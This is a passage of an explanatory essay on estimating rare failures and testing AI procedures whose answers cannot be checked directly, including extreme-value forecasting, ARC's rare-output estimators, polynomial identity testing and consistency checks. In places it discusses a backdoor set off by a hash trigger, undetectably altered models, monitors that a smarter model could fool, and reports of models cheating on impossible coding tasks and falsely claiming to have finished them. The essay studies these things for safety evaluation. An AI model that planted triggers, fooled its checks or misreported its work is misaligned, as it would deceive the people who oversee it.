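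Another way is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10¹². Testing can establish the failure rate of each version, and the joint rate can then be calculated by multiplication. But the versions may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Finding none wouldn't have proved independence either. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failures, even though the true rate is hundreds of times what independence would predict.

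This matters for amplification, which also builds a reliable whole from less reliable parts. Copies of a single model share far more of their faults than programs written by separate teams do. Christiano observed that an argument that misleads one person will also mislead ten copies of that person.

Butler and Finelli found one favourable case. If the system gets one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A procedure that makes only a few important decisions would also need fewer tests, but each test would take longer because it needs an answer from a target that is slower than the procedure.

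They concluded that engineers must either accept a more modest reliability requirement or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

### Forecasting from near misses

When a language model refuses a dangerous request, a pass-or-fail test does not record how close it came to complying. Jones and colleagues use this missing information to forecast failures that have not happened yet. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 1% chance will usually pass a single test, but it is much more worrying than one with a chance of one in a billion.

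Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small evaluation set.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, and read off the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

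The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail. They therefore also have to assume that the ten worst queries in the small set lie that far out.

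The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

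Across all the settings, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

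Such errors grow when the forecast covers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory, and computes the chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds a danger threshold. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one of a million queries does so is 63%. A forecaster whose estimate for each query is ten times too low would report less than 10%.

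Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and kept the distribution of queries fixed. Their simulated adversaries did not adapt to the model. The forecast therefore extends the result in the first row of the table above, but not those in the rows with selection pressure.

It also works only if bad failures come with milder ones that show up in a small sample. A hidden trigger breaks this assumption. Filan quotes an example from the Redwood paper, in which a model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random, so only about one input in 10²⁴ would set off the trigger. The ten worst queries in an ordinary sample would give no hint of it, or of the one bad orbit formula in the textbook.

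### Estimates from inside the network

A researcher who can see the model's computation has more evidence than its answers alone. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early comparison of methods at ARC, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular word, or piece of a word, as the most likely next output. They used eight input distributions and chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to be of much use. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran more than four billion samples.

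Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples heavily around them, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. It assumes that the search will find the regions containing most of the rare output's probability. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations (the numbers inside the network), and fits a probability distribution to them. It then calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output, even if no recorded input came close to doing so. One version splits each run's activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so a few thousand recorded runs yield millions of artificial ones. The method assumes that the fitted shape and the independence hold far beyond the recorded data.

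Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. Later work found weaknesses in each. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, and its estimate then drops to zero. Activation extrapolation has the problem that Butler and Finelli described. The step that prepares the activations removes correlations between them, but they can still depend on each other. Extreme values are also more common in real activations than they would be under the method's assumptions. In practice, activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, which is safer than underestimating it.

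Hilton still considers looking inside the model more promising than testing it from outside. With the hash trigger, for example, nobody can feasibly search for an input whose hash begins with 80 zeros. But someone who saw that the network computes a hash and then checks 80 bits could assume that the hash behaves like a random number and estimate the probability of such an input at 2⁻⁸⁰, without finding one.

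ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simpler case. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Butler and Finelli distrusted the same multiplication, but the aircraft engineers' only evidence of independence was the absence of joint failures, whereas here the evidence is the network's structure. If that structure had been misunderstood and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million.

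ARC is strict about what counts as knowledge of this kind. If a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs that an estimator has tried, ordinary statistics would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. But if the estimator's only other information suggests an average of zero, ARC's estimator should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ. The hundred known outputs count towards the average, but they don't change the estimate for the other inputs until the estimator has an explanation that connects them. This is close to the position Dai took on edge cases.

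ARC conjectures that, roughly, every network has an explanation of about the same size as the network that lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling in the same time. On trained networks, ARC hopes that such an estimator would do much better than sampling, because these networks have a lot of structure to exploit. The explanation is meant for an algorithm and might make no sense to a human reader.

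The best evidence so far comes from networks with no learned structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights and random inputs from a bell curve. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages and correlations of the network's internal values and some measures of how far those values depart from a bell curve. It does this without running any input through the network. It keeps only a limited number of these measures, on the assumption that the rest contribute little.

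For rare outputs, Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm with a sampler that had similar computing power, enough for 5,695 samples. When an event's probability is below about one in 5,695, such a sampler does worse than always guessing zero. At probabilities a hundred times lower, the algorithm's typical error was still under 30%. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the sampler could handle. However, the theoretical guarantees hold on average over random weights, and trained weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and networks designed by an adversary as open problems. They expect an estimator to need access to the training process, or to the adversary's method of selection, to find the relevant structure.

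Even a perfect estimator of this kind would measure failure only under a stated distribution. To deal with chosen questions, ARC proposes that an optimiser keep shifting the distribution towards inputs that cause catastrophes, while training changes the model to make catastrophes less likely. The scheme needs a detector to recognise catastrophic outputs, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Detecting discrepancies would be harder still, because the detector would need the target's answer to every question the optimiser produces. The estimator would therefore have to either run the target or rely on an understanding of it good enough to predict its answers.

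## When a sample can speak for every input

By random sampling, the planning office could put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, but that limit never reaches zero. When mathematicians already know something about a function, they can sometimes test it at three or four points and draw a justified conclusion about all the others.

### One wrong answer among N

Suppose a procedure matches the target on all but one of N possible questions, the bad question is equally likely to be any of them, and the tester knows nothing about how the answers to different questions are related. Testing q different questions then finds the bad one with probability q/N. The order of testing doesn't matter, because after each passed test the remaining questions are still equally likely to be the bad one. If the office has a million possible questions, a thousand tests have a one in a thousand chance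 of finding the single wrong answer. For the adding circuit, with 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, a billion tests a second for a year would have about a 0.03% chance of finding a single wrong sum.

A tester who can read both programs has more information, but still has no general method for deciding whether they agree on every input. For any program M, we can write two others. Program A answers "no" to every number. Program B, given a number t, runs M for t steps and answers "yes" if M has stopped by then and "no" otherwise. A and B agree on every input exactly when M never stops. So a method for deciding whether any two programs agree on every input would also decide whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that, so the agreement problem is undecidable.

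Logic circuits have a fixed number of inputs, so trying every combination of input values shows whether two circuits always give the same output. But 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Checking whether two circuits always agree is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs, such as an input on which the two circuits differ. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

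Both results are about arbitrary pairs, but particular pairs can be much easier. Some programs only add, subtract, multiply and divide, without loops or branches. In *Probabilistic Algorithms for Deciding Equivalence of Straight-Line Programs*, Ibarra and Moran showed that a randomised method can decide in a reasonable time whether two such programs are equivalent over an infinite field such as the rational numbers.

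### When one difference implies many

Polynomials show why arithmetic is so much easier. A polynomial in one variable is an expression such as 3x² + 5x + 1, and its degree is its highest power of x. Suppose the target T and the procedure P are both polynomials of degree at most 100, and all the numbers are remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003. These remainders form a field F, which means that adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them (except by zero) always gives another member of F.

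If P and T differ anywhere, then P − T is a polynomial of degree at most 100 that is not zero everywhere. Such a polynomial has at most 100 roots. P and T therefore agree on at most 100 inputs and disagree on at least 999,903. A random input fails to expose the difference with probability at most

d/|F| = 100/1,000,003 ≈ 0.0001.

If P and T differ, two independent inputs will both miss the difference at most once in 100 million tries, and three at most once in a trillion. The chance that P and T differ also depends on the prior, but the prior soon stops mattering. Someone who was initially 99% sure that they differed should lower that probability to at most about 1% after one agreement and about one in ten billion after three. In Dai's argument, a test could barely distinguish a perfect match from a procedure with one rare flaw, but no low-degree polynomial can have such a flaw.

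A polynomial in several variables can have infinitely many roots, as x² − y does over the real numbers. A tester who picks points by a fixed rule may therefore need (d + 1)ⁿ of them for n variables and degree d, or about 10²⁰ for ten variables and degree 100. Testing random points is far more efficient. Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that he and DeMillo published a version of this result in 1978 for software engineers working on program testing.

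The bound for several variables is still d/|F|. Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Schwartz-Zippel Lemma, Perfect Matching*, proves it by adding one variable at a time. The polynomial can be written as xₙᵏ·q + r, where k is the highest power of the last variable xₙ, q contains only the other variables, and r has only lower powers of xₙ. Since q has degree at most d − k, random values make it zero with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If q is not zero, substituting those values leaves a polynomial of degree k in xₙ alone, which a random xₙ makes zero with probability at most k/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

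A related test from the same lecture checks a product of matrices (square tables of numbers) without computing the product. Someone claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has a thousand rows and columns. If one of C's million entries is wrong, checking a random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. The tester can instead draw a list x of a thousand random numbers between 1 and 100 and compare A(Bx) with Cx. Each number in Cx depends on a whole row of C, so this test detects a single wrong entry at least 99% of the time. It takes about three million multiplications, while computing AB in the ordinary way takes a billion. A tester can therefore sometimes check a procedure against a target that would take too much computation to run.

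All of this requires P to have a low degree, as well as T. Suppose P equals T everywhere except at one input a. Then P − T is a multiple of

1 − (x − a)^1,000,002,

which is 1 at a and 0 at every other input. This polynomial has degree 1,000,002, so the bound on missing the difference is 1,000,002/1,000,003, and the tester is back to looking for one bad input among N.

According to *Spot checking polynomial identities* (2026), a wide range of computations can be restated as polynomial identities, a technique widely used in zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. But someone normally has to carry out a computation before proving its result this way, and nobody can carry out the ideal deliberation.

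### Correcting a program with its own answers

Some targets allow a guarantee for every input even when P has edge cases. Suppose T is linear, meaning that T(x + y) = T(x) + T(y), with inputs from a finite range in which addition wraps around at the end. Suppose also that P is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, and that a user needs T(x) for a particular x, which may be one of them.

The user draws a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). Each of the two inputs, taken separately, is equally likely to be anything in the range, so P gets each one wrong with probability ε. The chance that both answers are right is at least 1 − 2ε, and in that case

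P(x + r) − P(r) = T(x + r) − T(r) = T(x).

For example, a program might find remainders on division by 7 but always get 1,000 wrong. The user might draw r = 613 and run the program on 1,613 and 613. It returns 3 and 4. Subtracting gives 3 − 4 = −1, and adding 7 gives 6, the correct remainder for 1,000.

With ε at 1%, a single attempt is right at least 98% of the time for every x. If the user makes eleven attempts with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls below 3 in 100 million. This takes 22 calls to P. Opponents gain nothing, however carefully they choose x, because each call still uses a uniformly random input. P must not change between calls, though, because a program that stored r from one call could work out x from the other.

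Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published this method in 1990. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how it extends to multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials. To multiply x by y, for instance, the user splits each number into two random parts, multiplies each part of x by each part of y, and adds the four products. In all these cases the method relies on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to any question follows easily from the answers to random ones.

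The method needs P to be mostly right, and a second test can check most of this without knowing the correct answers. The tester draws random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Moshkovitz's 2016 lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare prove that, for functions from strings of bits to single bits, if P differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, each check fails with probability at least 2δ/9. If δ were 1% or more, 2,000 checks would all pass at most about 1.2% of the time, however large the range of inputs.

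But passing shows only that P is close to some linear function. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input passes every check. For remainders, Warmbrand therefore also tests whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1, which the zero program fails. The tester must know at least that the target satisfies this equation.

### A hash function in someone's head

At the other extreme is the hash-function example from the discussion with Krueger. Even similar inputs to a hash function give unrelated outputs. The commenter in *Assuming we’ve solved X, could we do Y* imagined a person whose brain contains a hash function H and a secret state S, neither of which the person can observe by introspection. In each period the following happens:

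1. The person takes an input and applies H to the state and the input together.
2. The first half of the result replaces S.
3. The second half is the output, which the person can observe and report.

The target is the output after n rounds, starting from an input X and presumably using each output as the next input. The person can find it by carrying out all n rounds, but at a minute per round, a million rounds would take almost two years.

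No sample of outputs lets a learner imitate H, so we can't train a model to stand in for the person. Copies of the person don't help either. A million of them can't run a million rounds in a minute by working in parallel, because each round needs the state left by the one before. If they take turns, each copy can write down its output but not the new S, so the next copy starts from the wrong state.

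The commenter meant H to stand for human philosophical deliberation, and S for any information in the brain that affects deliberation and changes with it, but that people can't observe in themselves. Taken literally, the example is very unlike human thought, because people who know someone well can often guess that person's opinions on new questions, whereas nobody could guess a hash function's output on a new input. The example proves that people can define and run a target that no scheme can speed up, but it doesn't show that deliberation is such a target.

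Krueger again replied that the human at the top can ignore the helpers. The commenter thought the example might apply even to a scheme with unlimited time. Krueger disagreed, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

Krueger is right if the person at the top is the original one, with the original S, and has as much time as the target takes. That person can ignore the helpers, run all n rounds and get the right output, but the scheme then saves no time because it is just running the target. A person with only an afternoon who ignores the helpers has to stop after a few hundred rounds. And once a trained model replaces the person, as in amplification, nobody at the top contains H. Krueger's reply therefore protects against bad advice, but it doesn't answer the example for any scheme meant to be faster than its target.

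In *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, Blum and Vempala (2020) study a milder version of the question and apply it to passwords. They ask whether someone can compute in their head a function that an observer can't predict, even after recording many of the person's answers and analysing them on a powerful computer.

A hash function has structure, because it is a short program and anyone who knows H and S can predict every output. But structure helps a tester only if the tester knows it. *Spoofing Generalization* (2021) considers a malicious developer who releases a poor model that appears good. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can alter a model so that no efficient test of its answers reveals the change.

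### What structure deliberation might have

Deliberation is presumably somewhere between a linear function and a hash function. It might be invariant, meaning that the answer doesn't depend on the wording of a question or the order of the options. Dai's ideal group, for example, should favour a given transit design equally often whether the question lists it first or second. Deliberation might also be coherent, meaning that the answer to a question fits the answers to its parts. A group that gives high ridership a 90% chance if fares stay low and a 30% chance if they rise, and thinks the two fare outcomes equally likely, should give high ridership a 60% chance overall.

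These assumptions about the target could be false. Real people are sensitive to wording and order, and a group may reach a different conclusion if it reads the same arguments in a different order. Invariance is more plausible for the whole distribution of outcomes than for any single run, and more plausible for an ideal group than for Hugh with one day.

If the target is invariant, a user can try something like self-correction by asking the procedure the same question in twenty wordings and taking the most common answer. This repairs errors that depend on the wording. It can't repair an error about the subject, such as the value of future passengers, because every paraphrase has the same subject. For linear functions, x + r could be any input, so the bad inputs couldn't be concentrated where the samples fell. Rewordings reach only a small neighbourhood of inputs, and a procedure with a very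 low average error can still be wrong throughout that neighbourhood.

Dividing a question produces subquestions that differ more from the original, but they are not random. Hugh asks about construction costs and maintenance because they matter to this decision, and these subquestions may share the feature that misleads the procedure. Nobody has a way to turn an arbitrary question about policy or ethics into random, typical questions whose answers determine the answer to the original. The theorems about debate instead rely on a condition that limits how much errors in the answers to subquestions can affect the final answer.

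### Consistent and wrong

Even without self-correction, testers who know a property of the target can find errors without knowing the correct answers. For example, if the target always gives paraphrases the same answer and the procedure answers two paraphrases differently, at least one of the procedure's answers is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such checks for models that estimate the probability of future events. The checks cover paraphrase, negation and several relations between a whole and its parts, including the one in the ridership example. A model fails a check if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from prediction markets and 47% of the ridership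 kind. Near the middle of the scale, the two forecasts in a failed paraphrase check are about ten points apart, so at least one is five or more points from any target that ignores wording. Since each failed pair contains at least one wrong forecast, the checks show, before the events are resolved, that at least 28% of the forecasts in the paraphrase pairs are off.

Later work also found inconsistency on easier tasks. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes one pattern in which a model asked for the relation of A to B works out the relation of B to A, then swaps the names without reversing the relation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that mainstream models had poor logical consistency on complex queries that combine facts with "and", "or" and "if". More recent models may do better, but passing these checks would be much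 weaker evidence of consistency than failing them would be of inconsistency.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the negation check on questions from news articles, however, it was slightly negative. They caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may just be both more consistent and more accurate.

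They then tried to make a forecaster more consistent with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they fitted together. This made the model more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but it did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. They also point out that a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance, the equivalent of the program that always returns 0, passes the paraphrase, negation and ridership checks.

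A model can also repeat the same error across samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model gave a wrong answer and then gave essentially the same answer in all 15 further samples. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while these repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a detector that relies on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

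A different model can catch some of these errors. On questions where one 14-billion-parameter model repeated an error, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal activations, and it did better in every comparison on repeated errors. But they had answer keys for trivia and school science. Training such a detector for discrepancies would require a supply of the target's answers.

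Consistency can't replace those answers because it excludes so little. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a set of tests that includes transitivity. If a model accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal, it should accept that a golden retriever is a mammal. This rule excludes only one of the eight possible combinations of yes-or-no answers to those three questions. Requiring opposite answers to a statement and its negation excludes two of the four possible pairs, but one of the remaining two pairs gets both answers wrong.

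Suppose a procedure judges transit designs by cost alone. Its answers can stay the same when the wording or order changes, its rankings can be consistent, and it can add up the costs of a design's parts correctly. It would pass every check in this section and still disagree with an ideal group that also cares about fairness whenever the cheaper design is less fair. Detecting the difference requires the group's answer to at least one question on which cost and fairness conflict. For a linear function on strings of n bits, n well-chosen answers determine all the others. Nobody knows how many answers would determine an ideal group's views on fairness, or whether the group could give them in time.

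## Why philosophical answers are hard to test

On philosophical questions, nobody can supply the ideal group's answers. Philosophical mistakes also take a long time to be noticed, training can reward answers for being convincing, and the important questions tend to share assumptions. Each difficulty could exist without the others, and fixing one may not help with the rest.

### No answer key

Dai's 2024 post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with the hands drawn by image generators at the time, which often had four or six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, but developers could fix this because anyone can spot a bad hand, photographers can take more pictures, and hand anatomy is well understood. Good philosophy is also scarce in the training data, and a lot of unhelpful text is labeled philosophy too. But nobody can quickly produce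 more good philosophy, state the principles that make it good, or easily tell whether a model has improved at it.

Some questions that call for philosophical reasoning have answers that somebody could observe. For example, whether the city's residents, if well informed, would regard an AI's decision as terrible depends on how people would react. Some writers on AI call skill at such questions, which are empirical but can't be tested directly, "weak philosophical competence". Experimenters can look for this skill in small problems whose answers they know and the AI doesn't, though Krueger's worry about generalising from quick questions to slow ones applies here too. "Strong" competence also covers questions such as what makes an action right. No later event will show whether the council should have accepted a small risk of a tunnel collapse to save every passenger ten minutes a day.

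*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) helps explain what makes a task hard to check. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could define exactly what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Asking more people then removes random errors but leaves any error they share.

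The paper, which is about using AI agents to do alignment research, proposes two substitutes for an answer key: tasks that experts judge well but other people judge badly, and research problems that somebody solved after the AI's training data ended. Both work less well in philosophy, where experts disagree about the main questions and rarely agree that anyone has solved one.

### How long a mistake can survive

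Sciences also hold on to mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Experiments seldom expose a mistaken theory in philosophy, so people have to find the flaw by argument.

Dai's examples of formal solutions that looked good and later turned out to be flawed are decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and Solomonoff induction. Ray Solomonoff published the latter in 1964 as a general method for predicting data. Before any data arrive, it gives a sequence of bits x the probability

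M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p in bits),

where the sum runs over the shortest programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add unused bits to another. A ten-bit program contributes about one in a thousand and a twenty-bit program about one in a million, so simple patterns start out more likely than complicated ones. To predict the next bit, the method compares M for the sequence with a 1 added and with a 0 added. If any program generates the data, the method's errors add up to a limited total, however long the sequence runs. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recalls that when he was about twenty, this seemed to him part of an elegant solution to the philosophy of science.

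He later raised a problem in the discussion *What does Solomonoff Induction actually say?*. For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number x whose probability is below some extremely tiny threshold, because the probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1. The description of x is short, so a universal distribution should make x reasonably likely. But P makes x almost impossible, so P isn't universal, and the same is true of every other distribution.

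Another participant objected that this wouldn't count as a description of x under Solomonoff induction, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai agreed. M is itself uncomputable, so no program can search through its values to find x. The objection removes the contradiction, but only by limiting the method to patterns that a program could produce. Suppose people found a box that reports whether any given program will ever stop, and nobody caught it in an error for a century. Turing proved that no program can give all the correct answers, so Solomonoff induction assigns zero probability to the box being right every time, whatever its record, while a sensible person would give it some chance.

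Dai argues in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that the obvious repair, allowing descriptions in a richer language such as second-order logic, also fails. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong formal system can define truth for its own statements, so people can always describe something that the repaired method can't express. Dai still thinks Solomonoff induction is "on the right track".

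Another flaw went unnoticed for more than fifty years. M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, and nobody can calculate it exactly. Defenders replied that versions of M built on different computers converge as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate M. But these approximations do not always converge, so the first reply fails for the approximations that the second relies on.

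An engineer who had built Solomonoff induction into a machine in 1970 could have tested it on ordinary data for decades without encountering the box. Its disagreement with careful human judgment would have been an edge case of the kind Dai describes. People did find the flaws by thinking, so philosophical mistakes can be corrected, but the danger is that somebody builds a flawed solution into a powerful system before anyone finds the flaw.

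A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that philosophers could get faster feedback by acting in the world, for example by founding a company. He thought humans are really bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Such experience may well improve someone's practical judgment, but when Dai asked which philosophical questions it would settle, the commenter's reply was mostly about decision-making skills and his own values.

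### Rewarding what convinces people

Without an answer key, developers could train an AI to give answers that people find plausible. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's answers to an ethical question is wrong but more convincing than any correct answer. If the developers draw a hundred answers and keep the most convincing, they will get such an error 10% of the time. With a thousand answers, they will get one 63% of the time, and with five thousand, 99%. Training that rewards plausibility selects for such errors in a similar way. After that training, people's approval is no longer independent evidence that an answer is right.

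*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that the errors that survive such training will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. It cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. The testers knew these tasks were impossible, but a philosopher who reads a persuasive argument for a false conclusion does not already know that the conclusion is false.

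Dai would rather train the AI on something other than plausibility, find an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to detect mistakes. His reason is that people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on which they meet first. A critic replied that the alternatives mostly rely on plausibility too, since an AI that imitates human philosophers copies what humans found plausible enough to write down, and consistency is a kind of plausibility. The critic is probably right that nobody can avoid plausibility altogether. But if developers have not trained an AI to satisfy a particular judge, its failure on that judge's test can still be informative.

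### Ten papers with one assumption

Even when each piece of evidence is sound, people can misjudge how strong the evidence is as a whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI model is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, together they are strong evidence that scheming is very unlikely. But they might all assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory might be wrong.

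To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that scheming has a 50% chance before anyone reads the papers. If the shared assumption is true, each study clears an honest model 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time. One favourable paper then multiplies the odds of honesty by 3, and ten multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and that in this case the studies clear a scheming model as often as an honest one. After n favourable papers, the odds of honesty are

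1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ) to 1.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the assumption is certain | Chance of scheming if the assumption has a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

The odds against scheming can never exceed 10 to 1, however many papers the agent writes. A reader who treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000. One more paper that doesn't depend on the assumption would lower the chance of scheming from 9.1% to 3.2%, a larger reduction than another ninety papers that do depend on it could produce.

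In this example everyone knows about the shared assumption. In practice, agents trained on the same data and their human reviewers may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when no two of them are related. Reading only the most important papers simplifies the sum, but the reader then has to trust whoever chose them.

Amplification and debate do not obviously solve this. A copy that reads one paper can assess it correctly and still not know that nine others rely on the same theory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings that may be wrong for the same reason. A debater could raise the shared assumption, but only after noticing it, and the judge would still have to decide how likely it is to be false.

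The same arithmetic applies to tests of a philosophical procedure. Its answers about fares, station sites and tunnel safety might all depend on one view of how to weigh benefits to rich and poor. If philosophers approved a hundred such answers, they would have tested that view roughly once. Few moral questions are as important as how to weigh those benefits, so philosophers also can't make up for the dependence by finding thousands of unrelated examples.

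### Knowledge that nobody can check

People know some things they can't test, so the difficulty of testing philosophical answers doesn't by itself mean that no one can know them. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that people know stars go on existing after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced some philosophical ability as a by-product. Developers could aim at that ability directly, so AIs should eventually surpass humans at it. The blogger thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and that AIs are likely to get closer to those answers than humans even if they fall short.

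The examples show that a belief can be knowledge without a test. But almost everyone agrees about the stars, so we learn little about how a procedure handles disputed questions by seeing that it matches people there. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In it, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory after each waking. The problem is to work out how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. The blogger is sure the answer is one third, while others are sure it is one half. At least one side is wrong despite feeling that it knows, so a tester can't use that feeling to decide which answers to trust.

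The comparison with evolution has a related weakness, because developers can aim only at what they can recognise. Some people think that moral facts are facts about what we would value under ideal conditions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, on this view, moral questions should be easier for an AI, because we can check what people would value. We can do so for a short deliberation but not for one lasting thousands of years, so the possible discrepancy remains.

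### A ladder of evaluators

Many people can see that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher without being able to write as he did. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if judging philosophy is generally easier than producing it, people could improve AIs' philosophical reasoning in stages. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would improve the AIs until they were somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on, so no grader would have to judge work far above its own level.

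This is a reasonable way to improve philosophical skill, but small failures can build up. If each step has a 2% chance of letting through a serious mistake that later steps don't correct, the chance of this happening at least once in ten steps is about 18%. A blind spot that all the graders share is worse, because each generation would approve it and pass it on.

Judging an answer can be as hard as producing one. In chess on boards of any size, checking whether a move is the best one is about as hard as finding the best move, because both may require looking through the replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. One participant in a discussion of AI and philosophy suggested that philosophical argument has the same structure. Another replied that if the only support for a conclusion is an exhaustive search through objections, people haven't gained useful knowledge from it. That may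 be right, but it doesn't help a grader decide whether an AI has overlooked a decisive objection.

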